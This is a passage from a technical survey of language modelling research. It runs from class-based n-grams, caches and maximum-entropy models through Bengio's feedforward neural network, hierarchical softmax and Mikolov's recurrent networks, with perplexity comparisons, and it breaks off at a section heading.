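Grouping words into classes makes unseen sequences rarer. Brown and colleagues estimated from their counts that 14.7% of the word trigrams in new text would be missing from the training text, but only 3.8% of the class trigrams. But a class model is less precise, because it distinguishes between words in the same class only by their overall frequency. On the Brown Corpus, the class model had a perplexity of 271, compared with 244 for a word trigram model. Interpolating the two gave 236, only 0.05 bits per word lower than the word model alone. The class model's main advantage was its size, about a third of the word model's.

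Later versions kept more of the context. In predictive clustering, the model predicts the class from the actual preceding words and then uses those words again to choose within the class:

P(Tuesday | party on) = P(WEEKDAY | party on) × P(Tuesday | party on, WEEKDAY)

This equation is exact, so it would change nothing if the estimates were perfect. It helps because smoothing works better on the two factors than on the original probability. "Party on Wednesday" is evidence that a weekday can follow "party on", even if "party on Tuesday" never occurred. Gao, Goodman and Miao point out in *The Use of Clustering Techniques for Language Modeling* that the best classes also depend on position. "A" and "an" follow the same words, so they should share a class when they are the words being predicted, but different words follow them, so they should be in separate classes when they are part of the context.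 In tests on Japanese and Chinese, the best of these methods made models more than 40% smaller at the same perplexity.

Goodman compared nine ways of using classes. The best reduced entropy by about 0.2 bits on small training sets and 0.1 bits on the largest, as expected of a method that compensates for scarce data. But with only 100,000 words of training text, some class models did worse than a model without classes. Many words in the vocabulary never occurred in so little text, so the program had no basis for classifying them.

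### Caches

A word that has already occurred in an article is much more likely to occur again. Roland Kuhn proposed a cache in 1988 to exploit this. In its simplest form, a cache interpolates the n-gram probability with the word's frequency in the article so far:

P(w | h) = (1 − λ) × P_ngram(w | h) + λ × P_cache(w)

Suppose the n-gram model gives "senator" a probability of 0.0002, and the word accounts for 3 of the article's first 200 words. With a cache weight of λ = 0.1, its probability rises to 0.00168, so "senator" takes 3.1 fewer bits to encode if it comes next. A word that is not in the cache loses a tenth of its probability and takes 0.15 more bits. The cache therefore lowers perplexity only if enough words recur, which they do in newspaper articles.

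A trigram cache also stores the article's word sequences, so it can complete a name or phrase from its first words. In Goodman's tests, it reduced entropy nearly twice as much as a cache of single words. The best caches reduced entropy by up to 0.6 bits with 100,000 training words and up to 0.23 bits with 284 million. The gain was smaller with more training data because a better-trained n-gram model makes fewer errors that a cache can correct.

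These reductions depend on the preceding text being correct, which it often isn't in speech recognition. If a recognizer transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", the cache raises the probability of "beach", and the recognizer may later transcribe "speech recognition" as "beach wreck ignition". Goodman could not reduce recognition errors with a cache filled from the recognizer's own output.

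### Sentence mixtures

Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf proposed training a separate model for each type of sentence. In business news, one type might cover market reports full of numbers, another promotions and mergers, and a third general news. The type of a new sentence is unknown, so the mixture averages over all the types:

P(w₁ … wₘ) = Σⱼ σⱼ × Πᵢ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁, type j)

The weight σⱼ is the probability of type j before the sentence begins. The formula averages the probabilities of whole sentences, so early words affect later predictions. If two types start with equal weights and the first five words are 16 times as probable under the market type, that type gets 94% of the weight for the sixth word. A trigram model would predict the sixth word from only the fourth and fifth. Each type's model is trained on only part of the corpus, so the mixture also interpolates it with a general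 model.

Sentence mixture models were the only addition whose value Goodman expected to keep growing with more text. They reduced entropy by about 0.1 bits with 100,000 training words and by nearly 0.3 bits with 284 million, where 64 sentence types worked much better than the usual four to eight. Iyer and Ostendorf had reported a 19% cut in perplexity with five types, while Goodman got only about 9% with four on similar data and could not explain the difference. The two baselines were trained on the same text but used different vocabularies and test sets, and had perplexities of 211 and 95.

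Clarkson and Robinson divided their training text by topic, trained a model on each part, and mixed the models with weights adjusted to fit the text at hand. On test text from several domains, the mixture cut a trigram model's perplexity by 24%, compared with 14% for a cache that gradually reduced the weight of older words.

### Trigger words and maximum entropy

A cache raises only the probability of words that have already occurred. Rosenfeld (1994), in *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, extended the idea with trigger pairs. For example, if "loan" occurs in an article, the model raises the probability of "bank" for the rest of the article.

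The difficulty is combining such clues. A bigram model has one estimate for "bank" after "the", and the trigger has another for "bank" in any article that mentions a loan. Interpolation averages the two with fixed weights, even where one is much more informative. Maximum entropy instead builds a single model that agrees with each statistic on average. Over all the places in the training text where "the" comes last, the model's average probability for "bank" must match the observed frequency, and the same must hold over all the places where "loan" has occurred earlier in the article. Many models satisfy these constraints. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to a uniform distribution. It has the form

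P(w | h) = (1/Z(h)) × λ₁^f₁(h,w) × λ₂^f₂(h,w) × …

Each feature fᵢ is 1 when its condition holds, such as "loan" in the history and "bank" as the next word, and 0 otherwise. Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training repeatedly multiplies each λᵢ by the ratio of the feature's observed frequency to its frequency under the current model.

The journal version, Rosenfeld (1996), *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, describes how to choose the triggers. The 20,000-word vocabulary allowed 400 million ordered pairs. Rosenfeld ranked them by mutual information, which depends on both how often a trigger occurs and how strongly it predicts the other word. By this measure, "stock" is a more useful trigger for "bond" than "Brest" is for "Litovsk", because "Brest" hardly ever occurs. For 68% of words, the best trigger was the word itself, so triggers duplicate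 much of what a cache does.

Rosenfeld trained the models on *Wall Street Journal* text and tested them on 325,000 words. The maximum-entropy model included triggers and skipping n-grams, and the caches stored rare words and word pairs.

| Model | Perplexity, 1 million training words | 5 million | 38 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 269 | 173 | 105 |
| Trigram and caches | 193 | 133 | 88 |
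| Trigram and maximum entropy | 191 | 118 | 75 |
| Trigram, maximum entropy and caches | 163 | 108 | 71 |

The full model cut the trigram's perplexity by 39% on the smallest training set and 32% on the largest. Maximum entropy cut perplexity by 16% to 19% compared with a trigram with caches, which is a fairer baseline. The full model trained on 1 million words did better than the trigram trained on 5 million, and with 5 million words it almost matched the trigram trained on 38 million.

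Perplexity depended on how the extra information was combined with the n-gram model, as well as on the information itself. On 1 million words, interpolating a bigram model with long-distance bigrams lowered perplexity by only 2%, whereas adding skipping n-grams to a maximum-entropy model lowered it by 8%. But maximum-entropy models were very slow to train. The largest took the equivalent of more than 200 days on one workstation, even after Rosenfeld dropped the rarer n-grams to save time. In Goodman's pilot experiments, maximum entropy did no better than comparable interpolated models, and he left it out of the 2001 combination.

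### How the gains combine

Goodman's combined model used Kneser-Ney smoothing, 5-grams, skipping, word classes, caches and four sentence types. On the largest training set, its perplexity was 41% lower than the Katz trigram's, an entropy reduction of about 0.76 bits. On the smallest set, the reduction was 0.91 bits. Interpolating an ordinary 5-gram to compensate for the poor word classes increased this to 1.006 bits, or 50% lower perplexity. Most of the gain on small and medium sets came from caches.

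Goodman's *Putting It All Together* reports an earlier version of the experiment that shows which additions overlap. It gives the change in perplexity when each one was added to a trigram, and the rise when it was removed from the full combination. These are the results for 290 million training words, converted to bits.

| Addition | Saving when added to Katz trigram | Saving when added to Kneser-Ney trigram | Loss when removed from full combination |
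|---|---|---|---|
| 5-grams | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Caches | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Skipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sentence mixtures | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Word classes | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Kneser-Ney smoothing | 0.05 | – | 0.29 |

Adding Kneser-Ney smoothing to a trigram model helps very little, but removing it from the full model raises perplexity nearly as much as removing 5-grams does, so a test on trigrams alone would have greatly underestimated its value. The gains from longer contexts and word classes both depend on it. With 10 million training words or fewer, using 5-grams made a Katz model worse but a Kneser-Ney model slightly better.

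Skipping loses most of its benefit when combined with the other techniques, probably because word classes and better smoothing provide many of the same gains. Sentence mixtures overlap with 5-grams. In the 2001 experiment, using 32 sentence types reduced entropy by 0.27 bits with a trigram but only 0.18 bits with a 5-gram. Caches overlap little with the other components because only caches use the earlier sentences of an article.

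The figures for 5-grams may be too high. The earlier experiment trained on other *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1994, the year of the test articles, which could have made long repeated phrases more common. The 2001 experiment excluded 1994 articles from training, and the total reduction was 41% instead of 45%. The savings were still nearly additive. On the largest training set, the separate savings over a Kneser-Ney trigram totaled about 0.9 bits, and the combination saved about 0.8.

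### The cost and the effect on speech recognition

These additions make a model much larger. Moving from trigrams to 5-grams at least doubles its size, the best class method nearly quadruples it, and sentence mixtures with skipping multiply it by about four again. Goodman estimated that the full model would be very roughly 32 times the size of a trigram model, and never built it. Instead, his program read the held-out and test texts first and stored only the counts it needed for them, which took about 1.5 gigabytes. This would not work in a product, because nobody knows in advance what its users will say.

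For the speech test, a recognizer produced 100 candidate transcriptions for each of about 600 utterances, and the language model helped choose among them. Without caches, the combination made 8.9% fewer word errors than the Katz trigram. Even a perfect choice from the candidates would have left 5.2% of the words wrong, which limited the possible gain.

A small reduction in word errors is less surprising when the language model's improvement is measured as entropy, in bits, rather than as perplexity. In the earlier experiment, the combination without caches cut perplexity by 38% on text without punctuation, which is a 10% cut in entropy. The word error rate fell from 9.7% to 8.9%, a relative drop of 8%. This fits Goodman's suggestion that errors fall roughly in proportion to entropy, although one pair of models is weak evidence. Rosenfeld's full model cut entropy by about 8%, and it cut errors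 by 10% when it adapted to the recognizer's own output.

### Was the progress an illusion?

Goodman concluded that most language modeling research, including the 2001 experiments, "presents the illusion of progress without the substance", because it compares new models with a weak baseline and ignores the computing resources they need. Papers typically observed that trigrams cannot capture long-distance dependencies, proposed a remedy, and reported a large improvement over a trigram. They almost never compared the new model with a well-smoothed 5-gram or with a trigram and a cache, although caches were more than ten years old. Some gave the new model a cache and the baseline none. Goodman conceded in a footnote that calling the Katz trigram a fair baseline was misleading.

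In the earlier experiment, the Katz trigram had a perplexity of 66.1 and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram had about 49.4, 25% lower. A new model could beat the trigram by 20% and still be worse than a standard n-gram model with better smoothing. If a cache helped the 5-gram as much as it helped the trigram, it would lower the perplexity to about 42. The full combination reached 36.4, so on this estimate skipping, classes and sentence mixtures contributed only about 0.2 of the 0.86 bits saved over the trigram.

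The gains from new kinds of model could also overlap with those from older ones. Ciprian Chelba and Frederick Jelinek had built a language model that analyses a sentence's grammar word by word, and reported an 11% improvement over a trigram. Goodman and Chelba interpolated this model with a class model and with a cache model of similar perplexity. Adding the grammatical model improved the cache model by 8.8% but the class model by only 5.3%, so roughly 40% of its benefit seemed to duplicate what classes already provided. Goodman took a pessimistic view of this result, and Chelba an optimistic one.

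The criticism is therefore sound for many individual results, but it goes too far for the field as a whole. Goodman's combined model beat a carefully tuned baseline on the same training and test text, and most of the separate gains remained when the techniques were combined. The combination still cut perplexity by 34% against a Kneser-Ney trigram on text without punctuation, which is a substantial improvement in prediction. The objection that such gains took too much memory and processor time is harder to answer. A combined system by Sven Martin and colleagues made 12% fewer recognition errors than a fair baseline, but its language model was four times as large and it used 32 times as much processor time. Goodman thought that more training text alone could probably have achieved as much.

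## Feedforward neural language models

An n-gram model stores a separate probability for every word sequence, so without word classes it cannot use similar sequences to estimate the probability of a new one. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) replaced the table of probabilities with a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. A longer article with the same title (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) tested the idea against stronger baselines. The network is feedforward, meaning it computes each prediction from the preceding words and carries nothing over to the next prediction.

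### How the network predicts a word

Like an n-gram model, the network uses a fixed number of preceding words. The largest one in the 2003 article, built for Associated Press (AP) news text, used five preceding words and a vocabulary of 17,964. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It looks up the vector of each preceding word, which has 100 numbers. All five positions share one table, so "cat" has the same vector wherever it occurs. Joined end to end, the five vectors make a list x of 500 numbers.
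2. A hidden layer of 60 units processes x. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the 500 numbers, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function.
3. An output layer calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary from the 60 hidden values. In this network it also used the 500 numbers in x, through direct connections that bypass the hidden layer.
4. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

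In symbols, with y for the list of scores:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(w | context) = exp(y_w) / Σᵥ exp(y_v)

H, U and W hold the weights, and b and d hold the constants. The hidden layer lets the effect of one preceding word depend on the others. Without it, each word would add its own fixed contribution to a score.

Training starts with random weights and word vectors. For each word of the training text, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the log probability of the word that came next, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises it. It adjusts the word vectors in the same way, at the same time. The AP network had about 11.9 million parameters. The number of parameters grows only linearly with vocabulary size and context length, while the number of possible n-grams grows exponentially with n.

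### How a prediction carries over to similar words

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, as do "the" and "a" and the other pairs of words, the network will also give a fairly high probability to "A dog was running in a room". With one alternative for each of six words, training on a single sentence raises the probability of 64 sentences, including itself.

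A toy network with one preceding word as input, vectors of two numbers and no hidden layer illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1.0, 0.2), "dog" (0.9, 0.3) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, 1.0). The score of "slept" is the first number times one output weight plus the second times another. When "cat slept" occurs in training, the update adds a multiple of the vector for "cat" to those two weights. If this raises the score of "slept" after "cat" by 0.50, it also raises the score by 0.46 after "dog" and lowers it by 0.14 after "Tuesday". As long as "slept" is improbable and the other scores do not change, its probability rises by about 65% after "cat" and 59% after "dog", and falls by 13% after "Tuesday". A Kneser-Ney model would also raise the probability of "slept" after other words, through its lower-order estimate, but regardless of whether they resemble "cat".

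Word classes also transfer evidence between words, but a hard class does so only among its members, which share all their statistics. Vectors allow degrees of similarity, and two words can be alike in some respects and different in others. Each word still has only one vector, so the financial and river senses of "bank" have to share it, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues acknowledged.

The word vectors have to suit the prediction task. In the 2000 experiments, Bengio and colleagues calculated vectors in advance from how often each word occurred in about 9,000 common contexts. With these vectors frozen, the network had a perplexity of 345.8, hardly better than the trigram baseline's 348. Training the vectors along with the network lowered perplexity to 265, a reduction of 0.38 bits per word. Starting from random vectors worked almost as well, so nearly all the benefit came from learning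 the vectors jointly with the network.

### The cost of the softmax

An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word without touching the rest of the vocabulary. The network can't, because the softmax divides by a total over all the words. For the AP network, one prediction takes roughly this many multiplications and additions:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 5 × 100 | 500 |
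| Hidden layer | 60 × (1 + 500) | 30,060 |
| Output scores | 17,964 × (1 + 500 + 60) | 10,077,804 |

The output layer accounts for 99.7% of the computation. Most of that comes from the direct connections, but without them the output layer would still account for 97%. Widening the context or the hidden layer increases the computation for every output score, and doubling the vocabulary nearly doubles the total.

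Training passed through the 14 million words five times, which required about 700 trillion operations for the predictions, not counting weight updates. Bengio and colleagues divided the output words among 40 processors, which each calculated the scores for their own share and exchanged only a few totals. Communication took a fifteenth of the time. The run still lasted about three weeks, or more than two years of processor time.

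### Results on the Brown and AP corpora

Bengio and colleagues merged all words that occurred three times or fewer in the Brown Corpus into one symbol. They converted the AP text to lower case and replaced its numbers, proper nouns and rare words with special symbols, which made it much easier to predict. The Kneser-Ney models in the table are the modified back-off kind from the SRILM toolkit. The last row shows the result of averaging the network's probabilities with those of the interpolated trigram.

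| | Brown | AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Training words | 800,000 | 14.0 million |
| Test words | 181,041 | 963,071 |
| Vocabulary | 16,383 | 17,964 |
| Interpolated trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser-Ney trigram | 323 | 127 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 321 | 117 |
| Best class-based n-gram | 312 | – |
| Network alone | 276 | – |
| Network and interpolated trigram | 252 | 109 |

The article reports improvements of about 24% on Brown and 8% on AP News, measured as how much higher the best n-gram's perplexity was than the network's. The usual calculation, as a reduction from the baseline, gives 19% and 7%, or 0.31 and 0.10 bits. On Brown, 0.13 of the 0.31 bits came from averaging the network with the trigram, which helped because the two models gave low probabilities to different words. The article reports only the averaged result for AP News, so the network's own contribution there is unknown.

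The neural network gained more from longer contexts than the n-gram models did. On the Brown corpus, one network's perplexity fell from 293 to 279 when its context grew from two preceding words to four, while Kneser-Ney improved by only two points between the trigram and the 5-gram. The benefit of the hidden layer is less certain. In results published in 2003, a network without a hidden layer had a perplexity of 310 and a similar network with 50 hidden units had 268, but the comparable figures published in 2000 were 275 and 265.

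The gain on AP News may be smaller because 14 million words gave the longer n-grams enough counts to be useful. The network may also have been undertrained, since it showed no sign of overfitting after five passes. In 2000, Bengio and colleagues reported a larger gain on 32 million words of French from the Canadian parliament, where the network and trigram together reached a perplexity of 44.8, compared with 54.1 for an interpolated trigram. That was the only baseline in the test, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

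### Goodman's test of the 2000 result

The first result on the Brown corpus looked even more impressive. A network with five words of context, mixed with an interpolated trigram, had a perplexity of 258, against 348 for the trigram alone. Bengio's group gave Goodman the data, with the same vocabulary and the same training, held-out and test splits. Goodman first confirmed the baseline, getting 350.6 with simple interpolation, and then built stronger n-gram models.

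| n-gram model | Perplexity | Network's saving over it, in bits | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram, the original baseline | 348 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Kneser-Ney trigram | 316 | 0.29 | 68% |
| Class-based 6-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 271 | 0.07 | 16% |
| Best combination | 254.6 | −0.02 | none |

About two-thirds of the gain therefore remains after a change of smoothing, and about a sixth remains after word classes are added. The best combination interpolated seven class and skipping estimates, with only four words of context and no cache. It did slightly better than the network, by a margin that Goodman called meaningless. With three words of context and no trigram mixed in, the network had a perplexity of 291, compared with 271 for a class-based 4-gram, although the class-based model included ordinary word n-grams.

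Goodman nevertheless judged the network's results very good. The network's mixture included the weak trigram and relied on it entirely for low-frequency events, so using a Kneser-Ney trigram instead would probably have lowered the perplexity of 258 considerably. One fairly simple network had also matched an elaborate combination of techniques that many researchers had developed separately. The small training set also favoured Goodman's models, because word classes help most when text is scarce.

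The best class-based model in the 2003 article scored 312 on Brown, well above the 271 that Goodman had reached two years earlier. The two sets of experiments don't match exactly, since the interpolated trigram scored 336 in one and 348 in the other. But if 271 is roughly the right baseline, the network's score of 252 was an improvement of about 0.10 bits, the same as on AP News. That is a more realistic estimate of the early gain over a good n-gram model than the 0.43 bits of the first comparison.

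### Log-bilinear models

A simpler network did at least as well on the AP text. Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, dropped the tanh hidden layer and used the word vectors for the output as well as the input. Their log-bilinear model combines the vectors of the preceding words into a guess at the vector of the next word, and then scores every word by how well its own vector matches the guess:

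r̂ = C₁r₁ + C₂r₂ + … + C₅r₅

score of w = r̂ · r_w + b_w

Here r₁ to r₅ are the vectors of the five preceding words, each Cᵢ is a matrix of weights for one position, and b_w reflects how common w is. Bengio's network has separate weights for every output word, so it has to learn separately that "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are likely in the same places. The log-bilinear model automatically gives similar scores to words with similar vectors.

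On Bengio's split of the AP corpus, the model had a perplexity of 117.0 with five words of context and 107.8 with ten. Mnih and Hinton compared this with 123.2 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, and longer n-grams did no better. Bengio's group, however, had measured 117 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram on the same test text. Mnih and Hinton suggested that the difference arose because a limitation of the SRILM toolkit had forced them to cut each set into 1,000 pieces. The cuts shorten the context of fewer than one test word in 200, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. Compared with the lower baseline, the five-word model is no better, and the ten-word model's advantage shrinks from 0.19 to 0.12 bits per word.

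Training details mattered about as much. In a preliminary experiment with 10 million training words and a different test set, the five-word model had a perplexity of 124.7, worse than the 116.2 of a Kneser-Ney 6-gram. Mnih and Hinton attributed part of the later improvement to using a lower learning rate (the size of each weight update) towards the end of training.

Averaging with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram lowered the perplexities of the two log-bilinear models to 97.3 and 92.1. The first figure is much lower than the 109 of Bengio's mixture, but that mixture contained the interpolated trigram, which was considerably weaker than a 5-gram.

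The formula gives each position the same weights whatever the other words are, but in "was Tuesday . We gathered together", the words before the full stop are little help in predicting "together". Zhang, Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *Improving a statistical language model by modulating the effects of context words*, added a small network that calculated a multiplier for each preceding word from the whole context, so it could give less weight to "was" and "Tuesday" and more to "We" and "gathered". This lowered the perplexity of the five-word model from 117.0 to 104.3, a reduction of 0.17 bits per word. Using the same number of hidden units to adjust the predicted vector directly lowered it only to 110.1.

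### Replacing the softmax with a tree

The log-bilinear model needs about 1.9 million operations per prediction, less than a fifth of the AP network's 10.1 million, but 97% of its operations still compute the output scores. The model took 6,420 minutes, about four and a half days, to make one pass through the AP training text.

Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, had already proposed a way to avoid scoring the whole vocabulary by arranging the words as the leaves of a binary tree. At each branching point the network estimates the probability of going left, and a word's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. For example, a word reached by turning left, right and left, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, has a probability of 0.36. The probabilities of all words add up to 1 automatically. A balanced tree for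 17,964 words needs about 14 decisions per word, and training on a word updates only the branching points on its path. The saving disappears if a program needs the probabilities of all the words.

Morin and Bengio built their tree from WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges words by meaning. On about a million words of text, the model ran more than 100 times as fast as the ordinary network. Its perplexity was lower than that of class-based trigrams but considerably higher than the ordinary network's. A tree can make a word hard to predict because every decision on the path to it must separate two groups of words, and the grouping may not suit the contexts.

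*A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model* (Mnih and Hinton, 2009) describes a way to learn the tree from text. The method first trained a log-bilinear model on a random tree. It then represented each word by the average of the vectors the model predicted where that word occurred, and recursively split the words into two groups. Some versions put a word in both groups if it fitted them almost equally well. The word's probability was then the sum over all its paths through the tree. The table gives results on the AP corpus with five words of context.

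| Output layer | Perplexity | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 151.2 | 4 |
| Learned tree, equal halves | 131.3 | 4 |
| Learned tree, uneven splits | 127.0 | 4 |
| Learned tree, doubtful words on both sides | 123.3 | 7 |
| Two such trees combined | 115.7 | 16 |
| Four such trees combined | 112.1 | 32 |
| Full softmax | 117.0 | 6,420 |

The choice of tree improved results by up to 0.25 bits at the same speed, which helps explain the weak result with WordNet. Four combined trees beat the full softmax and ran 200 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from the hierarchical models using a single weight for each number in a context vector instead of a full matrix. The comparison also leaves out the full softmax with a longer context, which had reached a perplexity of 107.8. Mnih and Hinton had hoped that the extra paths would go to words with several meanings, but most went to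 infrequent words that were hard to place.

Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal made training about 100 times as fast by estimating the softmax total from a small sample of words, but testing remained as slow as before.

### Short lists and resampling

Speech recognizers needed vocabularies several times larger than these, and their n-gram models were trained on hundreds of millions of words. Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, addressed both problems for a system that transcribed French broadcast news.

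To reduce computation, they first limited the network to a short list of the 8,192 most frequent of 65,301 words and used a Kneser-Ney 4-gram for the rest. The 4-gram also set the total probability of the listed words. If the 4-gram gave them a total of 0.9 after some context, and the network gave one of them 5% of that total, the word's final probability was 0.045. For a network with 500 hidden units and vectors of 120 numbers, the short list reduces the work per prediction nearly eightfold, from about 33 million operations to 4.3 million. It covered about 85% of the predictions needed during recognition.

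The second measure was resampling. One pass through 508 million words of newspaper text would have taken more than 12 days, so the program drew a new random sample for every pass. Each sample included all 4 million words of transcripts from the recognizer's training audio, which matched the task best, plus a tenth of an 88.5-million-word collection of commercial transcripts and a hundredth of the newspaper text. The table gives perplexities on the development text for each network alone and averaged with the 4-gram, which was trained on all 600 million words. The first network had vectors of 50 numbers, and the others had vectors of 120.

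| Training text for the network | Hours per pass | Network alone | With 4-gram | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (4-gram only) | – | – | 70.2 | 14.24% |
| Audio transcripts | 2.7 | 103.0 | 67.6 | 14.02% |
| Plus six fixed months of commercial transcripts | 14 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 13.88% |
| Plus a random tenth of the commercial transcripts | 9.7 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 13.81% |
| Plus a random hundredth of the newspaper text | 12 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 13.75% |

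Changing the sample at every pass worked much better than a fixed selection, although each sample was smaller. It lowered the network's own perplexity from 97.5 to 84.0, a drop of 0.21 bits. Most of this gain disappeared when the network was averaged with the 4-gram, because the 4-gram had already learned from all the text. Averaging the final network with the 4-gram gave a perplexity only 5%, or 0.08 bits, lower than the 4-gram alone. Averaging three networks brought the perplexity to 65.9 and word errors to 13.61%.

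On its own, even the best single network was 0.19 bits worse than the 4-gram. The comparison is uneven because the network trained on a random hundredth of the newspaper text in each pass, so 50 passes would have covered only about 40% of it, while the 4-gram counted every word. When both models used just the 4 million words of audio transcripts, the network was slightly better, with a perplexity of 103.0 against 107.4. The reduction in word errors was still useful in practice. The recognizer first used the 4-gram to produce a compact graph of possible transcriptions, and the network then rescored them in less than a twentieth of the recording's length.

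## Recurrent neural language models

A feedforward network with five words of context cannot use any earlier words, while a recurrent network has no fixed limit on its context. It processes a text one word at a time and combines each new word with its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the words before it. Jeff Elman tried this design around 1990 on sentences from an artificial grammar. Twenty years later, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Brno University of Technology trained a recurrent network on newspaper text and compared it with strong n-gram models.

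### How the network carries words forward

At each word, the simple recurrent network makes two calculations:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = softmax(V s(t))

The list w(t) has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the weights U selects the current word's vector. The weights W transform the previous state s(t−1). The function f is the logistic sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the new state s(t), which the weights V turn into a score for every possible next word. U, W and V stay the same at every step.

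*Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2012) illustrates the advantage of recurrent networks with the sentence "The sky above our heads is blue". "Blue" depends on "sky", but any number of words can come between them. A feedforward network needs separate weights for "sky" at each position, and training examples to set them. A recurrent network can keep "sky" in its state until it helps predict "blue". This memory is limited, because the state has a fixed size and every new word changes it.

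A recurrent network needs the same amount of computation for each prediction, however long the context. A network with 200 hidden units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words takes about 40,000 operations per prediction to update its state and 2 million to score the words.

### Backpropagation through time

The earliest of these networks were trained with ordinary backpropagation, which treats the previous state as a fixed input and so improves the current prediction without adjusting the earlier steps that produced that state. Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011) write in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* that if the network stores something useful for later, it does so "more by luck than by design".

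Backpropagation through time corrects this. The program saves the last few states and treats the steps between them as layers of a deep feedforward network that all share the same weights. It calculates the error in the current prediction and passes it back through V to the current state, then through W to the previous state, and so on. It then adds up the weight changes computed at each step and applies them together.

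The error signal changes size at every step back through time. In a network with a single hidden unit and a recurrent weight of w, each step multiplies the signal by w × s(1 − s), where s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid and never exceeds 0.25. With w = 2, the signal shrinks by at least half at each step, so less than a millionth of it remains after 20 steps. With w = 6 and s close to 0.5, it grows by about half at each step and is roughly 3,300 times as large after 20. A full network multiplies matrices instead of single numbers. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty of learning long-term dependencies to this product, following a 1994 analysis by Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi.

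Exploding gradients can overwrite the weights with meaningless values, but they are easy to detect and limit. Mikolov limited each error gradient in the hidden layer to the range from −15 to 15. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) instead proposed shrinking the whole gradient when its length passes a threshold, which preserves its direction. With a threshold of 5, for example, a gradient of (30, 40) becomes (3, 4). The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) still describes this method, since other deep networks have the same problem.

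Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that when a gradient is near zero, the distant word may be irrelevant, or the network may not have learned to use it. Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty on shrinking gradients, while the LSTM adds gates to the network itself.

Mikolov's group usually propagated errors back only about five time steps. The network can still carry information further, because each state feeds into the next. The 2011 paper on extensions compared the training methods on the Penn Treebank and on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations with 4 million words of training text.

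| Model | Penn Treebank, alone | With Kneser-Ney 5-gram | Switchboard, alone | With Kneser-Ney 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141 | – | 92.9 | – |
| Feedforward network | 141 | 118 | 85.1 | 77.5 |
| Recurrent, ordinary backpropagation | 137 | 113 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| Recurrent, backpropagation through time | 123 | 106 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

On the Penn Treebank, switching from a feedforward to a recurrent network lowered cross-entropy by only 0.04 bits per word, and the better training method lowered it by another 0.16. On Switchboard, each change lowered it by about 0.07 bits per word.

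### The first results on newspaper text

In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) trained a recurrent network with ordinary backpropagation on up to 6.4 million words from the *New York Times*. They measured perplexity on 230,000 held-out words from a *Wall Street Journal* speech recognition task. The baseline was a 5-gram model with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, trained on the same text. They also mixed the two models, giving the network a weight of 0.75 and the 5-gram a weight of 0.25.

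| Training words | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | With one recurrent network | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 0.35 |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | 0.50 |

The reduction of around 50% reported in the abstract required several networks and a further technique. Mikolov and colleagues let some networks continue training on the test text, updating the weights after each word was scored. This method, later called dynamic evaluation, works much like a cache, but it can also raise the probability of related words, so frequent mentions of "dog" make "cat" more likely. The following results are for models trained on 6.4 million words.

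| Model | Perplexity | Bits saved over 5-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 221 | – |
| Best single network | 171 | 0.37 |
| Best single network and 5-gram | 152 | 0.54 |
| Three networks and 5-gram | 143 | 0.63 |
| Three adapting networks and 5-gram | 121 | 0.87 |
| Fixed and adapting networks mixed | 112 | 0.98 |

The 5-gram had no cache, so the last two rows compare a model that adapts to the test text with one that doesn't. The 35% reduction in perplexity from 221 to 143 is a fairer measure of the new method. Even the best single network had a perplexity 23% lower than the 5-gram's.

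The effect of adaptation also depended on sentence order. On the development recordings, the three adapting networks and the 5-gram cut the word error rate from 13.5% to 11.1%. On the evaluation recordings, where the sentences did not follow one another, adaptation raised the rate from 15.5% to 16.3%.

### The Penn Treebank comparison

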